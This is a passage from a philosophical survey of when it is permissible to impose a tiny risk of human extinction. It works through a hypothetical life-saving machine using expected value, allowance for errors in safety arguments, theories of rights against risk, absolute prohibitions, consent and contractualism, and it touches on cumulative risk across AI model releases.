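value = worse outcome + *r*(*p*) × (better outcome − worse outcome)

Here *p* is the probability of the better outcome, and *r* is a function that represents the person's attitude to risk. It must rise from 0 at *p* = 0 to 1 at *p* = 1. If *r*(*p*) = *p*, the formula gives the ordinary expected value. If *r*(*p*) = *p*², the person is cautious. With an even chance of saving 9 or 11 lives, the expected number is 10, but the cautious value is 9 + ¼ × 2 = 9.5, so the cautious person would rather save 10 for certain.

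In the test run, the better outcome is 10,000 lives saved, with a probability of 0.999999. The worse outcome is 8 billion deaths. Squaring 0.999999 gives about 0.999998, which doubles the weight on the accident:

−8,000,000,000 + 0.999998 × 8,000,010,000 ≈ −6,000

The ordinary calculation gave the run an expected net gain of about 2,000 lives, while the cautious one gives an expected net loss of 6,000. The cautious calculation also lowers the highest acceptable risk from 1 in 800,000 to 1 in 1.6 million.

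This theory fits the common feeling that a small chance of disaster deserves more weight than its probability alone would give it. But the formula doesn't determine how cautious to be. A bold director who used the square root of *p* would value the run at about +6,000. People may choose their own attitude to risk when they gamble with their own lives, but the director's attitude would apply to everybody. Beckstead and Thomas point out that the theory also doesn't prevent fanaticism. Every chance above zero keeps some weight, so a tiny chance of a large enough benefit can still outweigh a certainty.

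### Adding up the risks

Each of these approaches can go wrong if people apply it to one decision at a time. Kosonen imagines an asteroid heading for Earth and many defence systems, each with a tiny chance of stopping it at a small cost. Together they would almost certainly stop it, but if every operator treats a tiny chance as zero, nobody fires and the asteroid hits. Small contributions to a danger add up in the same way, as with Parfit's reactor components.

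In *Why am I not terrified of AI?* (2023), the computer scientist Scott Aaronson introduced the "Faust parameter", the highest total probability of human extinction that a person would accept in order to continue developing AI. His own is 2 percent. According to Häggström, Aaronson accepts this risk because many other things threaten humanity, and AI might save people from them. The risk is still large, 20,000 times that of the test run, and it amounts to 160 million expected deaths among people now alive.

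Häggström, writing just before OpenAI released its GPT-5 model in August 2025, warns against applying such a figure to each new model. If 2 percent is acceptable for one release, it would seem acceptable for the next, and for every release by every competitor. After *n* releases with independent risks of 2 percent, the chance that humanity is still alive is 0.98 to the power *n*. It is 82 percent after 10 releases. After 35, it is

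0.98^35 ≈ 0.49

so extinction has become more likely than survival. To keep the total over 35 releases at 2 percent, each release could carry a risk of only about 0.06 percent, or 1 in 1,700.

The total risk depends on whether the releases carry independent risks. If the 2 percent reflected doubt about a single fact, such as whether any system of a certain kind would turn on people, the first release would settle the question and later releases would add no risk. But each new model is usually more capable than the last, so the safety of earlier models is weak evidence that the new one is safe. The true total is probably between 2 percent and the figure calculated by assuming independence. Either way, a limit on risk has to specify the period and activities it covers, or a series of decisions that are each acceptable can together exceed it.

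### When the calculation may be wrong

The discussion so far has assumed that the one-in-a-million figure is correct. In practice, the director would read it in a safety report, which could contain a mistake. *Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) shows how much this possibility matters. Let X be the catastrophe and A the statement that the report's argument is sound. The report gives only P(X|A), the probability of the catastrophe if the argument is sound. The director needs P(X), which also accounts for the possibility that the argument is unsound.

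The catastrophe can happen in two ways that exclude each other: either the argument is sound and the unlikely event occurs anyway, or the argument is flawed and the event occurs. The probability of each is the chance of being in that situation multiplied by the chance of catastrophe there. Adding the two gives

P(X) = P(X|A) × P(A) + P(X|not A) × P(not A)

Suppose that the report puts the risk at one in a billion. The argument looks solid, with only a 1-in-1,000 chance of a serious flaw, and even if it is flawed, the chance of catastrophe is only 1 in 1,000. Then

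P(X) = (0.000000001 × 0.999) + (0.001 × 0.001) ≈ 0.000001001

or just over one in a million. The risk is about a thousand times the reported figure, and almost all of it comes from the possibility of a mistake. A smaller figure in the report would barely help. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) records that a physicist once spoke of a probability below 10^-40 for a disaster at a particle collider, but with the same allowance for error the answer would still be one in a million.

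If the test run's one-in-a-million risk is itself a calculated figure, the same allowances raise the true risk to about two in a million. Expected deaths then rise from 8,000 to 16,000, while the run still saves just under 10,000 people. The expected-value case for starting the machine therefore fails, even if only people now alive count.

A 1-in-1,000 chance that an argument is flawed is not a pessimistic estimate. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 biomedical papers if all were scrutinized as closely as the leading ones, and many flawed papers are never retracted. The mistake may be in the calculation, the model or the underlying theory. NASA lost a Mars probe in 1999 to a calculation error, because one piece of software used imperial units and another expected metric. The designers of the Castle Bravo nuclear test used a model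 that left out the source of most of the bomb's energy. Lord Kelvin calculated that the Earth was between 20 and 40 million years old because the theory of his time did not include radioactive heating, which was still unknown. If each of the three parts has a 1-in-1,000 chance of being wrong, the argument has about a 3-in-1,000 chance of being flawed.

Hatfield (2022), in *Quantification of Unknown Unknowns in Astronomy and Physics*, compared two statistical methods of allowing for unforeseen errors and applied them to three scientific problems. Allowing for these errors roughly doubled the ordinary range of uncertainty but raised the probabilities of extreme results by many orders of magnitude, so hidden errors distort small probabilities most. The two methods' estimates of those probabilities usually agreed to within a factor of about ten.

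If a risk is estimated at one in a billion, an error can have overstated it by at most one in a billion but could have understated it by far more. The essayist Scott Alexander, in *Confidence levels inside and outside an argument*, explains why a lottery is different. Even someone who doubts every detailed theory of how lotteries work should put a player's chance of winning a lottery with a billion players at one in a billion. When an argument turns out to be flawed, people return to what they would have believed without it. For the lottery that is still one in a billion, but for a new machine it might be almost anything.

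The hardest number to estimate is therefore P(X|not A), the risk if the argument fails. Without an upper limit on this number, the formula could be used to forbid anything, even dropping a pencil. Ord and colleagues reply that dropping a pencil has no plausible way of destroying the world, so not dropping it seems just as likely to cause a catastrophe, and the two risks cancel out. Hiller and Hasan (2023), in *How to Save Pascal (and Ourselves) From the Mugger*, give a similar "many muggers" answer to a stranger who promises an astronomical reward in return for a little money. This answer does not help the director, because engineers can describe how the machine could kill people.

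The formula also applies to the paper that proposes it. Suppose there is a 90 percent chance that Ord and colleagues are wrong and that the director should take the report at face value. The risk is then 0.9 × one in a billion plus 0.1 × one in a million, or about one in 10 million, still a hundred times the reported figure. This makes Monton's proposal less useful in practice than it appears, because a laboratory can easily calculate a risk below 1 in 2 quadrillion but can seldom be sure enough of the calculation to ignore the risk.

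### What counts as having checked

Checking can lower the risk by making a hidden mistake less likely. The table starts from a reported probability of one in a billion, which by itself would mean 8 expected deaths.

| Chance that the argument is flawed | Risk if it is flawed | Overall risk | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100,000 | about 80,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in a million | about 8,000 |
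| 1 in a million | 1 in 1,000 | 2 in a billion | 16 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in a million | 2 in a billion | 16 |

The third row shows the effect of adding a second argument, assuming it reaches the same result, has its own 1-in-1,000 chance of error and is fully independent of the first. Arguments are rarely fully independent. Hatfield observes that pointing two telescopes at the same thing can reveal a fault in one instrument, but not a shared misunderstanding of the physics. Similarly, comparing two safety reports that rely on the same theory would not reveal an error in that theory.

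Rereading the report is therefore a weak check. Ord and colleagues recommend that other people repeat the calculations, that researchers look for independent theories and models, and that they test the method on smaller, more common accidents where possible. They also propose dividing the experts into two teams, one to assess the risk objectively and one to argue that the danger is real, and having the teams criticize each other's work over several rounds. The second team matters because people who want a project to go ahead tend to find that it is safe. Price writes that before the space shuttle Challenger exploded in 1986, NASA's managers were aiming for a 1-in-100,000 risk of catastrophic failure, while engineers put the actual risk at about 1 in 100.

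Price argues that the burden of proof should depend on how bad each kind of mistake would be. Criminal courts put the burden on the prosecution because convicting an innocent person is so bad. Emergency wards do the reverse with suspected heart attacks, treating many healthy people in order to miss very few sick ones. If the director wrongly keeps the machine off, 10,000 people die whom it could have saved, whereas wrongly starting it may kill 8 billion. Häggström likewise holds that AI developers should have to show that the risk is small before they release a system.

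Price's argument is strongest as a reason to investigate a danger. He objects that the editors of *Nature*, who urged people in a 2023 editorial to stop talking about an AI doomsday, could not have been certain enough to dismiss the possibility. But a probability high enough to justify taking a risk seriously may still be too low to justify banning the technology. The interests of the 10,000 people who need the machine also count, and requiring complete certainty that it is safe would deny it to them however strong the evidence.

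The expected-value limit of 1 in 800,000 gives a more definite standard. If the calculated risk is one in a million, but would be 1 in 1,000 if the safety argument were flawed, then the chance of a flaw must be no higher than about 1 in 4,000. A single report of the quality of an ordinary published paper does not meet that standard. An objector need only describe a plausible way the machine could kill everyone. The director must then show, with the help of people who gain nothing from the run, that the chance of a flaw in the safety argument is within the 1-in-4,000 limit.

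## Arguments from rights and absolute prohibitions

In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), the philosopher Robert Nozick asked how likely a rights-violating harm must be before imposing the risk of it also violates the victim's rights. Killing an innocent stranger violates a right, and an act with a 99 percent chance of killing the stranger presumably does too. It is much less clear whether an act with a one-in-a-million chance does. Nozick thought the question posed a serious problem for theories of natural rights, including his own.

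Rights limit what people may do to one another for the sake of a better overall outcome. If each of the 8 billion people has a right not to be put at risk, a net gain of 2,000 expected lives might not justify the director in going ahead with the test run.

### The case for a right against risk

McCarthy (1997), in *Rights, Explanation, and Risks*, defends what he calls the Risk Thesis, which holds that people have a right not to have others impose any risk of harm on them, however small. He argues that this right would explain many things people already believe. For example, a scientist may expose someone to radiation in an experiment only if that person agrees. A bystander may use force to stop a game of Russian roulette, and the state may punish the player even if the gun does not fire.

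Someone can accept this right without believing that a risk is itself a harm. *Risk and Rights* (Steigleder 2012) summarises an argument for this by the legal philosopher Stephen Perry. Suppose that a quarter of the men who breathe a toxin at work will develop a lung disease. Whether a particular man falls ill depends on his constitution, so the 25 percent figure describes the group and the limits of what anyone knows about it, not an injury to him. Perry still holds that exposing the men can infringe their rights, because people who have an interest in not being harmed also have an interest in keeping that interest secure.

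The legal philosopher John Oberdiek argues that imposing a risk diminishes a person's autonomy. Someone who lays a trap on a footpath takes away a safe route, even if no walker steps in it. On this view, the test run would diminish everyone's autonomy, because it would leave nobody on Earth a safe place to go.

### Thomson's stove

Judith Thomson imagined turning on her stove and accidentally causing her neighbour's death. She held that she ought not to have caused the death, but that it was permissible to turn on the stove. Michael Zimmerman replies that these claims cannot both be true. Turning on the stove was how she caused the death, so if she ought not to have caused it, she ought to have left the stove off. He concludes that turning it on was permissible, and so rejects the claim that she ought not to have caused the death.

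Thomson (1990) describes a similar case in *The Realm of Rights*. A man comes home at nine, as he always does, and flips the light switch. Through coincidences that nobody could have predicted, the switch sends a small flash of lightning through the house next door, narrowly missing the neighbour. Thomson is willing to say that the man acted wrongly, though he was not at fault.

Part of the disagreement may come from the word "ought", which can be relative to all the facts or only to the available evidence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* illustrates this with a doctor who can choose among three drugs for a skin complaint. Drug A will partly relieve it. Of drugs B and C, one will cure it completely and the other will kill the patient, but the doctor cannot tell which. The doctor ought to prescribe the cure given all the facts, but drug A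 given the evidence. Likewise, Thomson ought to have left the stove off given the facts, but not given her evidence. The director can act only on evidence, so Zimmerman's verdict is the useful one for deciding about the test run.

### The paralysis problem

A right not to be exposed to any risk seems to forbid almost everything people do. Martin Smith (2024), in *Probability, Normalcy, and the Right Against Risk Imposition*, gives the example of making toast, which carries perhaps a one-in-billions chance of starting a fire that kills a neighbour, and driving is far more dangerous. Thomson considers a man who throws a log onto a public road. Even someone in Hong Kong that day could, in principle, have flown home and tripped over it, but she doubts that the man infringed the rights of everyone in the world who might have reached the road.

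Philosophers call this the paralysis problem. McCarthy answers that rights are not absolute. If he suddenly falls ill and only a drug belonging to someone away on holiday can save him, he may take it, but he infringes the owner's rights and owes compensation. Many philosophers therefore distinguish infringing a right from violating it, which means infringing it without sufficient justification.

McCarthy holds that infringing a right is permissible if the good it does sufficiently outweighs the burden on the person who holds the right. He measures the burden of a risk by multiplying the harm by its probability. A Sunday drive needs very little justification, while speeding needs a good reason, such as getting an injured person to hospital. In normal circumstances, nothing justifies exposing somebody to high levels of radiation.

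Smith objects that this makes rights too easy to override. If making toast infringes the neighbours' rights, then a preference for toast over bread is enough to override them. McCarthy is more worried that people do not take small risks to large numbers of people seriously enough. Steigleder tries to avoid trivial infringements by defining the right as a right not to be exposed to risks of harm without sufficient reason. He adds a right, within limits, to act in ways that put others at some risk, because people would otherwise lose too much of their freedom.

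In *Deontology and safe artificial intelligence*, D'Alessandro discusses another paralysis argument, from the philosophers Andreas Mogensen and William MacAskill. Ordinary acts, such as driving to a shop, slightly change when other people conceive children, and therefore which children exist. Those children will suffer harm and cause it. If causing harm is much worse than failing to provide a benefit, and worse than allowing harm, people should do as little as possible. Mogensen and MacAskill offer this as a challenge to theories that draw these distinctions. D'Alessandro favours Charlotte Unruh's reply that causing harm is no worse than allowing it when the act, judged in advance, does not raise anyone's risk of harm.

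The result of applying McCarthy's rule to the test run depends on whether the burdens are added together. The burden on any one person is a one-in-a-million chance of death, which is trivial compared with saving 10,000 lives. Added together, the burdens come to 8,000 expected deaths. McCarthy provisionally accepts that rights add up in this way, and he thinks the good probably has to be much greater than the burden. Saving 10,000 people while causing 8,000 expected deaths would not meet that standard. If the good had to be ten times the burden, for example, the highest permissible risk would fall from 1 in 800,000 to 1 in 8 million.

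### Setting a minimum risk

The threshold view avoids paralysis more directly by holding that imposing a risk wrongs someone only when the probability of harm exceeds some level. If the level is 1 in 100,000, people may make toast without infringing any rights, because the risk to others is lower than that.

McCarthy tests the view that imposing a risk on someone infringes their rights only if the risk exceeds a threshold. In his example, a man wants to dispose of a poisonous chemical cheaply. Dumping it in a pond would give one neighbour a 1-in-100,000 chance of dying, while pouring it into a river would give each of a million people a one-in-a-million chance. If the threshold lies between these two figures, only using the pond would infringe anyone's rights, so as far as rights go, the man should choose the river. Yet using the river would cause 100,000 times as many expected deaths, with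 about a 63 percent chance of killing at least one person.

The threshold view also permits some kinds of Russian roulette. Smith sets the threshold at 1 in 500,000 and imagines a player who picks at random from 100,000 revolvers, only one of which holds a bullet. Each gun has six chambers, so the victim's chance of dying is 1 in 600,000, which is below the threshold. According to the threshold view, the player infringes no right, but it seems that anyone may use force to stop the game.

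McCarthy suggests that the player's intentions explain why Russian roulette is worse than an equally risky drive. Smith answers with two cases. In the first, a man whose toaster is broken plays Russian roulette only because someone has offered him toast in return. He does not want to endanger anybody, but he acts hardly any better than an ordinary player. In the second, a man makes toast he does not want, only to impose a tiny risk on his neighbour. The neighbour would not be justified in breaking the man's fingers to stop him, even though the man is malicious.

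Nozick proposed a different explanation, that roulette, unlike mining or running trains, has no social value and is not a normal or important part of people's lives. Smith replies that making toast would not become as bad as roulette if few people owned toasters, and that roulette would not become acceptable if it were an old custom. The appeal to social value is more promising than the appeal to custom, but it again requires weighing benefits, which a threshold was supposed to make unnecessary.

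### Paying for the risk

Another way to avoid paralysis is to permit small infringements as long as whoever imposes the risk pays compensation, either to everyone exposed or only to those who are harmed.

Paying everyone who is put at risk is hardly practical. McCarthy supposes that driving past someone might impose a one-in-ten-million risk of death. At $10 million per life, the figure American agencies use, the driver would owe that person a dollar. Having to find and pay every pedestrian would prevent almost as much driving as a ban. Paying only the injured is much closer to what people do now.

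Paying for exposure and paying for harm cost the same for the machine that causes separate deaths. Paying 8 billion people $10 each comes to $80 billion, and so does paying $10 million to each of 8,000 bereaved families. For the test run, paying for exposure still costs $80 billion, but paying for harm costs nothing, because the run either kills no one or kills everyone and leaves nobody to pay. A promise to compensate the victims therefore cannot justify the run.

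People would at least receive a payment made in advance. The director would then have to compare an $80 billion bill with 10,000 lives valued at $100 billion, which is the same expected-value comparison in dollars. But people normally waive a right by consenting, and sending them $10 does not show that they agreed to accept the risk in return.

### Normal and abnormal accidents

Smith thinks these difficulties come from measuring risk only by probability. Another measure is how much explanation a bad outcome would need. If one of the 100,000 revolvers kills the victim, there is little to explain, because the bullet had to be somewhere. Any sequence of winning lottery numbers also needs little explanation, however improbable it is. But if making a slice of toast kills a neighbour, people will ask about the wiring, a possible gas leak, and why nobody raised the alarm.

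Smith makes the idea more exact by ranking possible courses of events by how abnormal they are, with the most normal at zero. The abnormality of a harm is the rank of the most normal course of events in which the act leads to that harm, minus the rank of the most normal one in which the act happens at all. The difference is zero for a death in the roulette case, however many revolvers there are, and large for a death in the toast case. Smith proposes that people have a right against acts that could harm them in a sufficiently normal way.

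This right forbids playing Russian roulette on someone but permits making toast. It also covers some risks spread over a crowd. If it would be fairly normal for somebody in the crowd to suffer harm, it must be fairly normal for some particular person to suffer it, and that person's right is infringed.

On this view, whether the test run infringes anyone's rights depends on how the machine works. If it relies on a random physical event that kills everyone one time in a million, the run is like Russian roulette with a million chambers, and it infringes everybody's rights. It would still do so if the chance were one in a trillion. But if everyone dies only when two safeguards fail because of unrelated faults, the accident would need a special explanation, so the run might infringe nobody's rights, even though the probability of catastrophe is the same.

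Smith accepts a consequence of this kind. In his example, high fences and trespass laws keep people away from the poisoned river, but so many people live nearby that there is still a 64 percent chance that someone will get in and be harmed. Any such harm would be abnormal, so on his view pouring the chemical into the river may infringe no one's rights. He suggests that people who find this unacceptable look for a principle other than a right against risk. He also notes that one could accept two rights, one against probable harms and one against normal harms.

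Dangerous technology makes it hard to give up the right against probable harms. The loss of a space shuttle is abnormal in that it needs a special explanation, which investigators spend months looking for, but NASA's engineers had put the chance of it at about 1 in 100. Smith tentatively connects normality with responsibility, suggesting that a man who kills a neighbour by making toast is not fully responsible because he did not know about the faulty wiring and could not control it. A director who has read a list of the machine's possible faults cannot claim that they were outside his awareness and control.

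### Absolute prohibitions and repeated runs

Some philosophers hold that certain acts are wrong whatever the consequences. Elizabeth Anscombe thought this about knowingly punishing an innocent person. Robert Nozick took a nearly as strict view of violating rights, but he left open whether people might violate them to avert a "catastrophic moral horror".

Frank Jackson and Michael Smith argued in 2006 that absolute prohibitions fail when people are uncertain. In their main example, a skier is about to start an avalanche that will kill ten people, and the only way to save them is to shoot the skier. Nobody knows whether the skier means to kill them. If the prohibition is on killing the innocent, someone has to decide how likely the skier's innocence must be before the prohibition applies.

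Huemer (2010), in *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk*, sets out the possible ways to apply an absolute prohibition on punishing the innocent when guilt is uncertain. If the prohibition applies whenever there is any chance of innocence, courts can never punish anybody. If it applies only when innocence is certain, it almost never applies. The remaining option is a threshold probability of innocence, below which good consequences can justify punishment and above which nothing can.

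The threshold leads to a paradox. Suppose that nobody may run a more than 1-in-100,000 risk of killing innocent people, whatever the benefit. One test run, at one in a million, is within the limit, and its benefits may justify it. But if the director plans twenty runs with independent risks, the chance of an accident is

1 − 0.999999^20 ≈ 0.00002

or about 1 in 50,000, which is over the limit. The director may carry out each run but may not carry out all twenty. The total risk is a matter of arithmetic, as with repeated releases of AI models. The paradox is that the same conduct seems to be permitted when described as twenty acts and forbidden when described as one. Huemer says it breaks the principle that "two rights don't make a wrong".

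One way to defend a threshold is to ask who could object. If a court convicts twenty defendants, each faces only the risk of his own wrongful punishment. Adding these risks together gives no one a stronger complaint, so the court may consider each case separately. This is a good defence for the court but does not help the director, because all twenty runs endanger the same 8 billion people, each of whom could object to the combined risk of 1 in 50,000.

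The director could instead treat the limit as an allowance for all the runs together. Ten runs just fit within it, and the eleventh is forbidden. Whether a run is permissible then depends on the other runs. Oddly, the eleventh is wrong even though it is no more dangerous than the first, but people accept the same thing about a spending limit. Deciding who shares the allowance is harder. If twenty laboratories each carry out one run and each has its own allowance, humanity faces the same 1-in-50,000 risk and nobody has done anything wrong.

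Martin Smith's measure avoids the paradox because an accident in one of twenty runs is no less abnormal than an accident in a single run. But the same is true of an accident in one of a million runs, and that many runs would have about a 63 percent chance of killing everyone.

Giving each death infinite weight does not work either. Martin Smith, in *How to Model Lexical Priority*, describes a doctor who must choose among three cures for a fatal disease, which have a 20 percent, a 1 percent and a one-in-100-million chance of killing the patient. Any positive probability multiplied by an infinite loss is infinite, so the three cures are rated equally bad, although the doctor plainly ought to choose the third.

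Absolutists can also restrict the prohibition to intentional killing. Huemer reports that Jackson and Smith doubt people can ever be certain of their own intentions. A more important problem is that the director does not intend to kill anyone, so the prohibition would not apply to the test run, however risky it was.

McCarthy's approach creates no paradox, because twenty runs bring twenty times the benefit as well as about twenty times the risk. However, the prohibition is then no longer absolute. For most technologies that tradeoff seems right, but some philosophers have thought that the prohibition should remain absolute when the survival of humanity is at stake.

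### Jonas's wager

In *The Imperative of Responsibility* (1979), the philosopher Hans Jonas argued that nobody may ever make the existence of humanity a stake in a wager. People may gamble with what belongs to them, and most actions put other people's interests at some risk. But Jonas held that only the need to avert a supreme evil, never the hope of improving life, could justify risking everything.

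This principle forbids the test run because the run would risk humanity's existence to save 10,000 people, without making humanity any more likely to survive. It would still forbid the run if 10 million people would be saved. Unlike Bostrom's argument about future generations, the principle does not depend on an estimate of how many people might live in the future.

Taken literally, however, it forbids far too much. D'Alessandro points out that almost every possible act has some chance of causing serious harm, so a ban on all such acts would leave an agent unable to do anything. Jonas's ban covers only the end of humanity, but Häggström's point about crossing the street applies to it too. Leaving the machine off also carries some chance of extinction, because one of the 10,000 people who die might have been the scientist who would have prevented a later disaster. The ban therefore forbids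 both of the director's options.

The director might instead choose whichever option makes extinction least likely. This rule would allow the version of the machine that lowers the risk from other causes by two in a million. But it would also require the director to let 10,000 people die to reduce the chance of extinction by 10^-30. Huemer raises the same objection to any theory that gives one kind of consideration absolute priority, because a minute chance of serving that consideration would settle every decision.

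A more sensible reading of Jonas relies on the word "wager". Steigleder defines a risk as a real or realistic possibility of harm, and on this reading a person wagers humanity's existence only when there is a realistic way for the act to destroy it. Engineers can describe how the test run could kill everyone, but nobody can do that for crossing a street. This makes the principle usable, and it still forbids the run. However, the principle still depends on a threshold, because "realistic" sets one without giving a number, and people who want to go ahead will tend to set it high.

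### Rights and expected value compared

Some of these views agree with expected value about the test run, but for different reasons.

| View | May the director start the run? | What would change the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Expected value, people now alive | Yes, and must | A risk above 1 in 800,000 |
| Expected value, 10^16 future lives | No | A risk below about 1 in a trillion |
| Right against any risk, if the good must be ten times the burden | No | A risk below 1 in 8 million |
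| Threshold of 1 in 100,000 | Yes | More than ten runs |
| Right against normal harms | Depends on the machine | A different way for the accident to happen |
| Ban on wagering humanity's existence | No | A supreme evil that only the run could avert |

A right against risk can permit the director to start the machine but, unlike expected value, cannot require it. The 10,000 people who need the machine would have a claim of their own only if they had a right to be rescued. Steigleder's theory includes some rights to assistance, but few people who believe in rights think that a right to be rescued is as strong as a right not to be killed.

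If people have rights, it also matters who benefits. It is hard to say who has a complaint when the 10,000 beneficiaries are drawn at random from the world's population, but if they are paying customers, non-customers have a much stronger case that the director is using them.

People who will never exist have no rights for the director to infringe, so most of these views exclude the enormous number of possible future people central to Bostrom's 2013 argument. Under these views, any objection to the run rests on the risk to people now alive.

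The views also differ on what outsiders may do. McCarthy holds that people may use proportionate force to stop someone from impermissibly infringing others' rights. If the test run is an infringement of that kind, a technician who cuts the power is defending 8 billion people. On an expected-value view, the technician would first have to show that cutting the power is likely to do more good than harm.

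## Arguments from consent and from what can be justified to each person

People can waive their rights by consenting, so objections based on rights would lose most of their force if all 8 billion people agreed to the test run. But the director has no realistic way to get that agreement. Even if only one person in a million refused, that would be 8,000 people.

### Asking everyone

In one of Häggström's examples, a taxi driver reaches a drawbridge that has begun to open and asks the passengers whether to try to jump it. The jump would save five minutes, with a 1 percent chance of killing everyone in the car. The passengers would refuse, but the driver asked them, whereas the head of an AI company who releases a dangerous system has asked almost none of the people whose lives are at stake.

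In medicine, the rule of informed consent requires a doctor to explain the risks of a treatment, which the patient may then refuse. Hansson (2006), in *Informed Consent Out of Context*, argues that this rule does not carry over to engineering projects, which affect people as a group. Hardly any large project could go ahead if everyone affected had a veto, but without one people cannot opt out and so have not given informed consent. Saner (1982), in *Imposed Risk Controversies*, gives the example of a pilot who would need permission from everybody living under the route.

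Hansson mainly objects that under informed consent, people can only accept or refuse a finished proposal and have no part in developing the alternatives. If the director asks only "May I start the machine?", nobody gets to suggest waiting a year for a safer one. Hansson thinks informed consent may still suit a company's dealings with individual employees and customers, so the laboratory could properly ask its own technicians for consent.

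### What people would agree to

Some philosophers ask instead what people would agree to under fair conditions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes two versions of this idea, from the economist John Harsanyi and the philosopher John Rawls. Both imagined people choosing the rules of a society before they know their position in it. Harsanyi's people assume they are equally likely to be anyone, so they choose the society with the highest expected well-being. Rawls's people know nothing about their chances, so they choose the society whose worst position is as good as possible, a rule called "maximin".

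The people in Harsanyi's thought experiment would approve the test run, by the same small margin as in the expected-value calculation. Rawls meant his maximin rule for choosing a whole social order, and it gives odd results for a single decision. The worst position is death both if the machine stays off, when 10,000 people die, and if it runs and fails, so maximin favours neither choice. But if the machine only made phones cheaper, maximin would forbid running it at any risk above zero, even 10^-30.

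Hansson (2004), in *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk*, objects that the people in such a thought experiment would not all adopt the same rule for handling risk. If they agree only because the philosopher has given them all the same rule, that rule settles the question and their agreement adds nothing.

Saner objects that a person's willingness to accept a risk in return for a benefit does not entitle anyone else to impose it. Plenty of people would take a dangerous job for high pay, but no employer may force them into it.

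Saner's own proposal limits each person's yearly risk of serious injury. People may stop an activity that exposes them to a risk of about 1 in 100,000 or more, but they may not stop it if the risk is 1 in 10 million or less. If the risk is around 1 in a million, they should compromise with whoever is running the activity. For example, a company that stores explosives near an office might buy a concrete box for a few hundred dollars, and the worried neighbour might pay part of the cost. The test run falls in this middle range. But only the risk to each person matters under this standard, so an explosion that would kill one neighbour counts the same as one that would kill everybody on Earth.

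### Deciding by vote

Häggström accepts that informed consent does not suit projects on this scale, but he still thinks AI companies need democratic consent. He has in mind elections in which the risks of AI are a central issue and voters understand those risks. In 2025 he wrote that neither condition was met.

A vote avoids the veto by allowing a majority to bind everyone else. If 70 percent of the world voted for the test run, the other 2.4 billion people would face the risk without having agreed to it. People usually accept being outvoted on taxes partly because they can try to reverse the decision at the next election, but nobody could reverse an extinction. That seems a good reason to require more than a bare majority, although it does not determine how large the majority should be. Opinion polls can indicate how a vote might go, but they do not give anyone the authority to impose the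 risk.

A vote also limits the director's power. Maheshwari and Nyholm argue that imposing a risk is sometimes wrong because it involves domination, or subjection to someone else's unchecked power. They borrow an example from republican political theory, in which a kind master lets an enslaved man do whatever he likes. The man is still not free, because the master could change his mind at any time. A director who alone decides whether 8 billion people face a risk has similar power, even if the director is careful and well-meaning. A public body that could stop the run and answered to the people exposed would reduce the domination, even without everyone's consent.

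### A fair exchange of risks

In his own proposal, Hansson starts from a right not to be exposed to risk and asks when something overrides it. He rejects the rule that a risk is acceptable whenever the total benefits outweigh the total risks, because it allows some people to profit by endangering others. Requiring each risk to benefit the person exposed to it would be too strict. A pedestrian gains nothing from a particular stranger's drive, so this requirement would stop nearly all traffic.

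People can, however, exchange risks. Each driver bears a risk from the others and in return may drive too. The risks exchanged can also differ. One person lives near a factory that makes a product she never uses, while somebody in another town lives near the factory that supplies her. Both may be better off under a system that allows both factories. But a system could benefit everyone and still be unfair, for instance if one class did all the dangerous work and gained only slightly from it. Hansson therefore concludes that a risk is acceptable only if it is part of "an equitable social system for risk-taking" that works to the exposed person's advantage.

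The original test run seems to pass, because it improves everyone's prospects slightly and equally. If only the laboratory's staff benefited, the run would fail unless outsiders gained enough from other parts of the system.

A risk of extinction is hard to include in such an exchange, though, because an accident in the test run would end every exchange at once. When a car kills someone, by contrast, driving continues and other people still benefit from it. Hansson similarly argues that expected value is a fairly safe guide to road safety because chance differences even out over many accidents, but that they could not even out over something like a nuclear war.

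His rule also leaves open when to judge whether a system works to somebody's advantage. Allowing people to drive may have worked to a pedestrian's advantage until a car killed him. Philosophers who ask what can be justified to each person disagree about whether to judge before or after the outcome.

### Contractualism under risk

Contractualism is the view that an act is wrong if every principle permitting it could be reasonably rejected by someone affected. T. M. Scanlon, its best-known defender, allows people to reject a principle only for personal reasons, such as its effect on their own lives, and does not allow different people's complaints to be added together. Endörfer (2025), in *Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions*, gives the example of killing Bob to spare ten million people slight discomfort. Bob's complaint is far stronger than any one of theirs, so killing him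 is wrong, however many people would benefit.

That works when everyone knows the outcome, but the legal scholar Barbara Fried points out that people almost never do. Even someone who aims a gun at another person's head and pulls the trigger is not certain to harm them, because the gun might misfire. A contractualist therefore has to decide how strong a complaint a person has about being exposed to a risk of death.

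Johann Frick's 2015 article "Contractualism and Social Risk" defends the ex ante answer, which multiplies the harm by its probability. Rüger (2018), in *On Ex Ante Contractualism*, describes Frick's main example, in which a virus will kill a million children unless they receive one of three vaccines. Vaccine 1 saves them all but leaves each with a paralysed leg. Vaccine 2 gives each child a 99.9 percent chance of full health and a 0.1 percent chance of death, so about 1,000 will die. Vaccine 3 works perfectly for 999,000 children and fails for 1,000 whose names the doctors already know.

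Frick first considers one child, Ann. If full health is worth 10, life with a paralysed leg 8 and death 0, Vaccine 2 is worth 9.99 to her and Vaccine 1 only 8. A doctor who cared only about Ann would give her Vaccine 2. The same is true of every other child, so the doctor can tell each of them that Vaccine 2 was the best choice for them at the time. The doctor could not say this to the 1,000 known victims of Vaccine 3.

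On the ex post view, the strength of people's complaints depends on the harm they end up suffering. Under Vaccine 2, some child is practically certain to die, and that child has a stronger complaint than a child left with a paralysed leg, even though nobody yet knows which child will die. The ex post view therefore chooses Vaccine 1. Scanlon originally took this view but later changed his mind, crediting Frick's work.

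Critics of the ex post view say it forbids too much. Elizabeth Ashford argues that avoiding every remote risk to people who gain nothing from an activity would be extremely burdensome. Aaron James objects that, on this view, complaints of death always outweigh other complaints.

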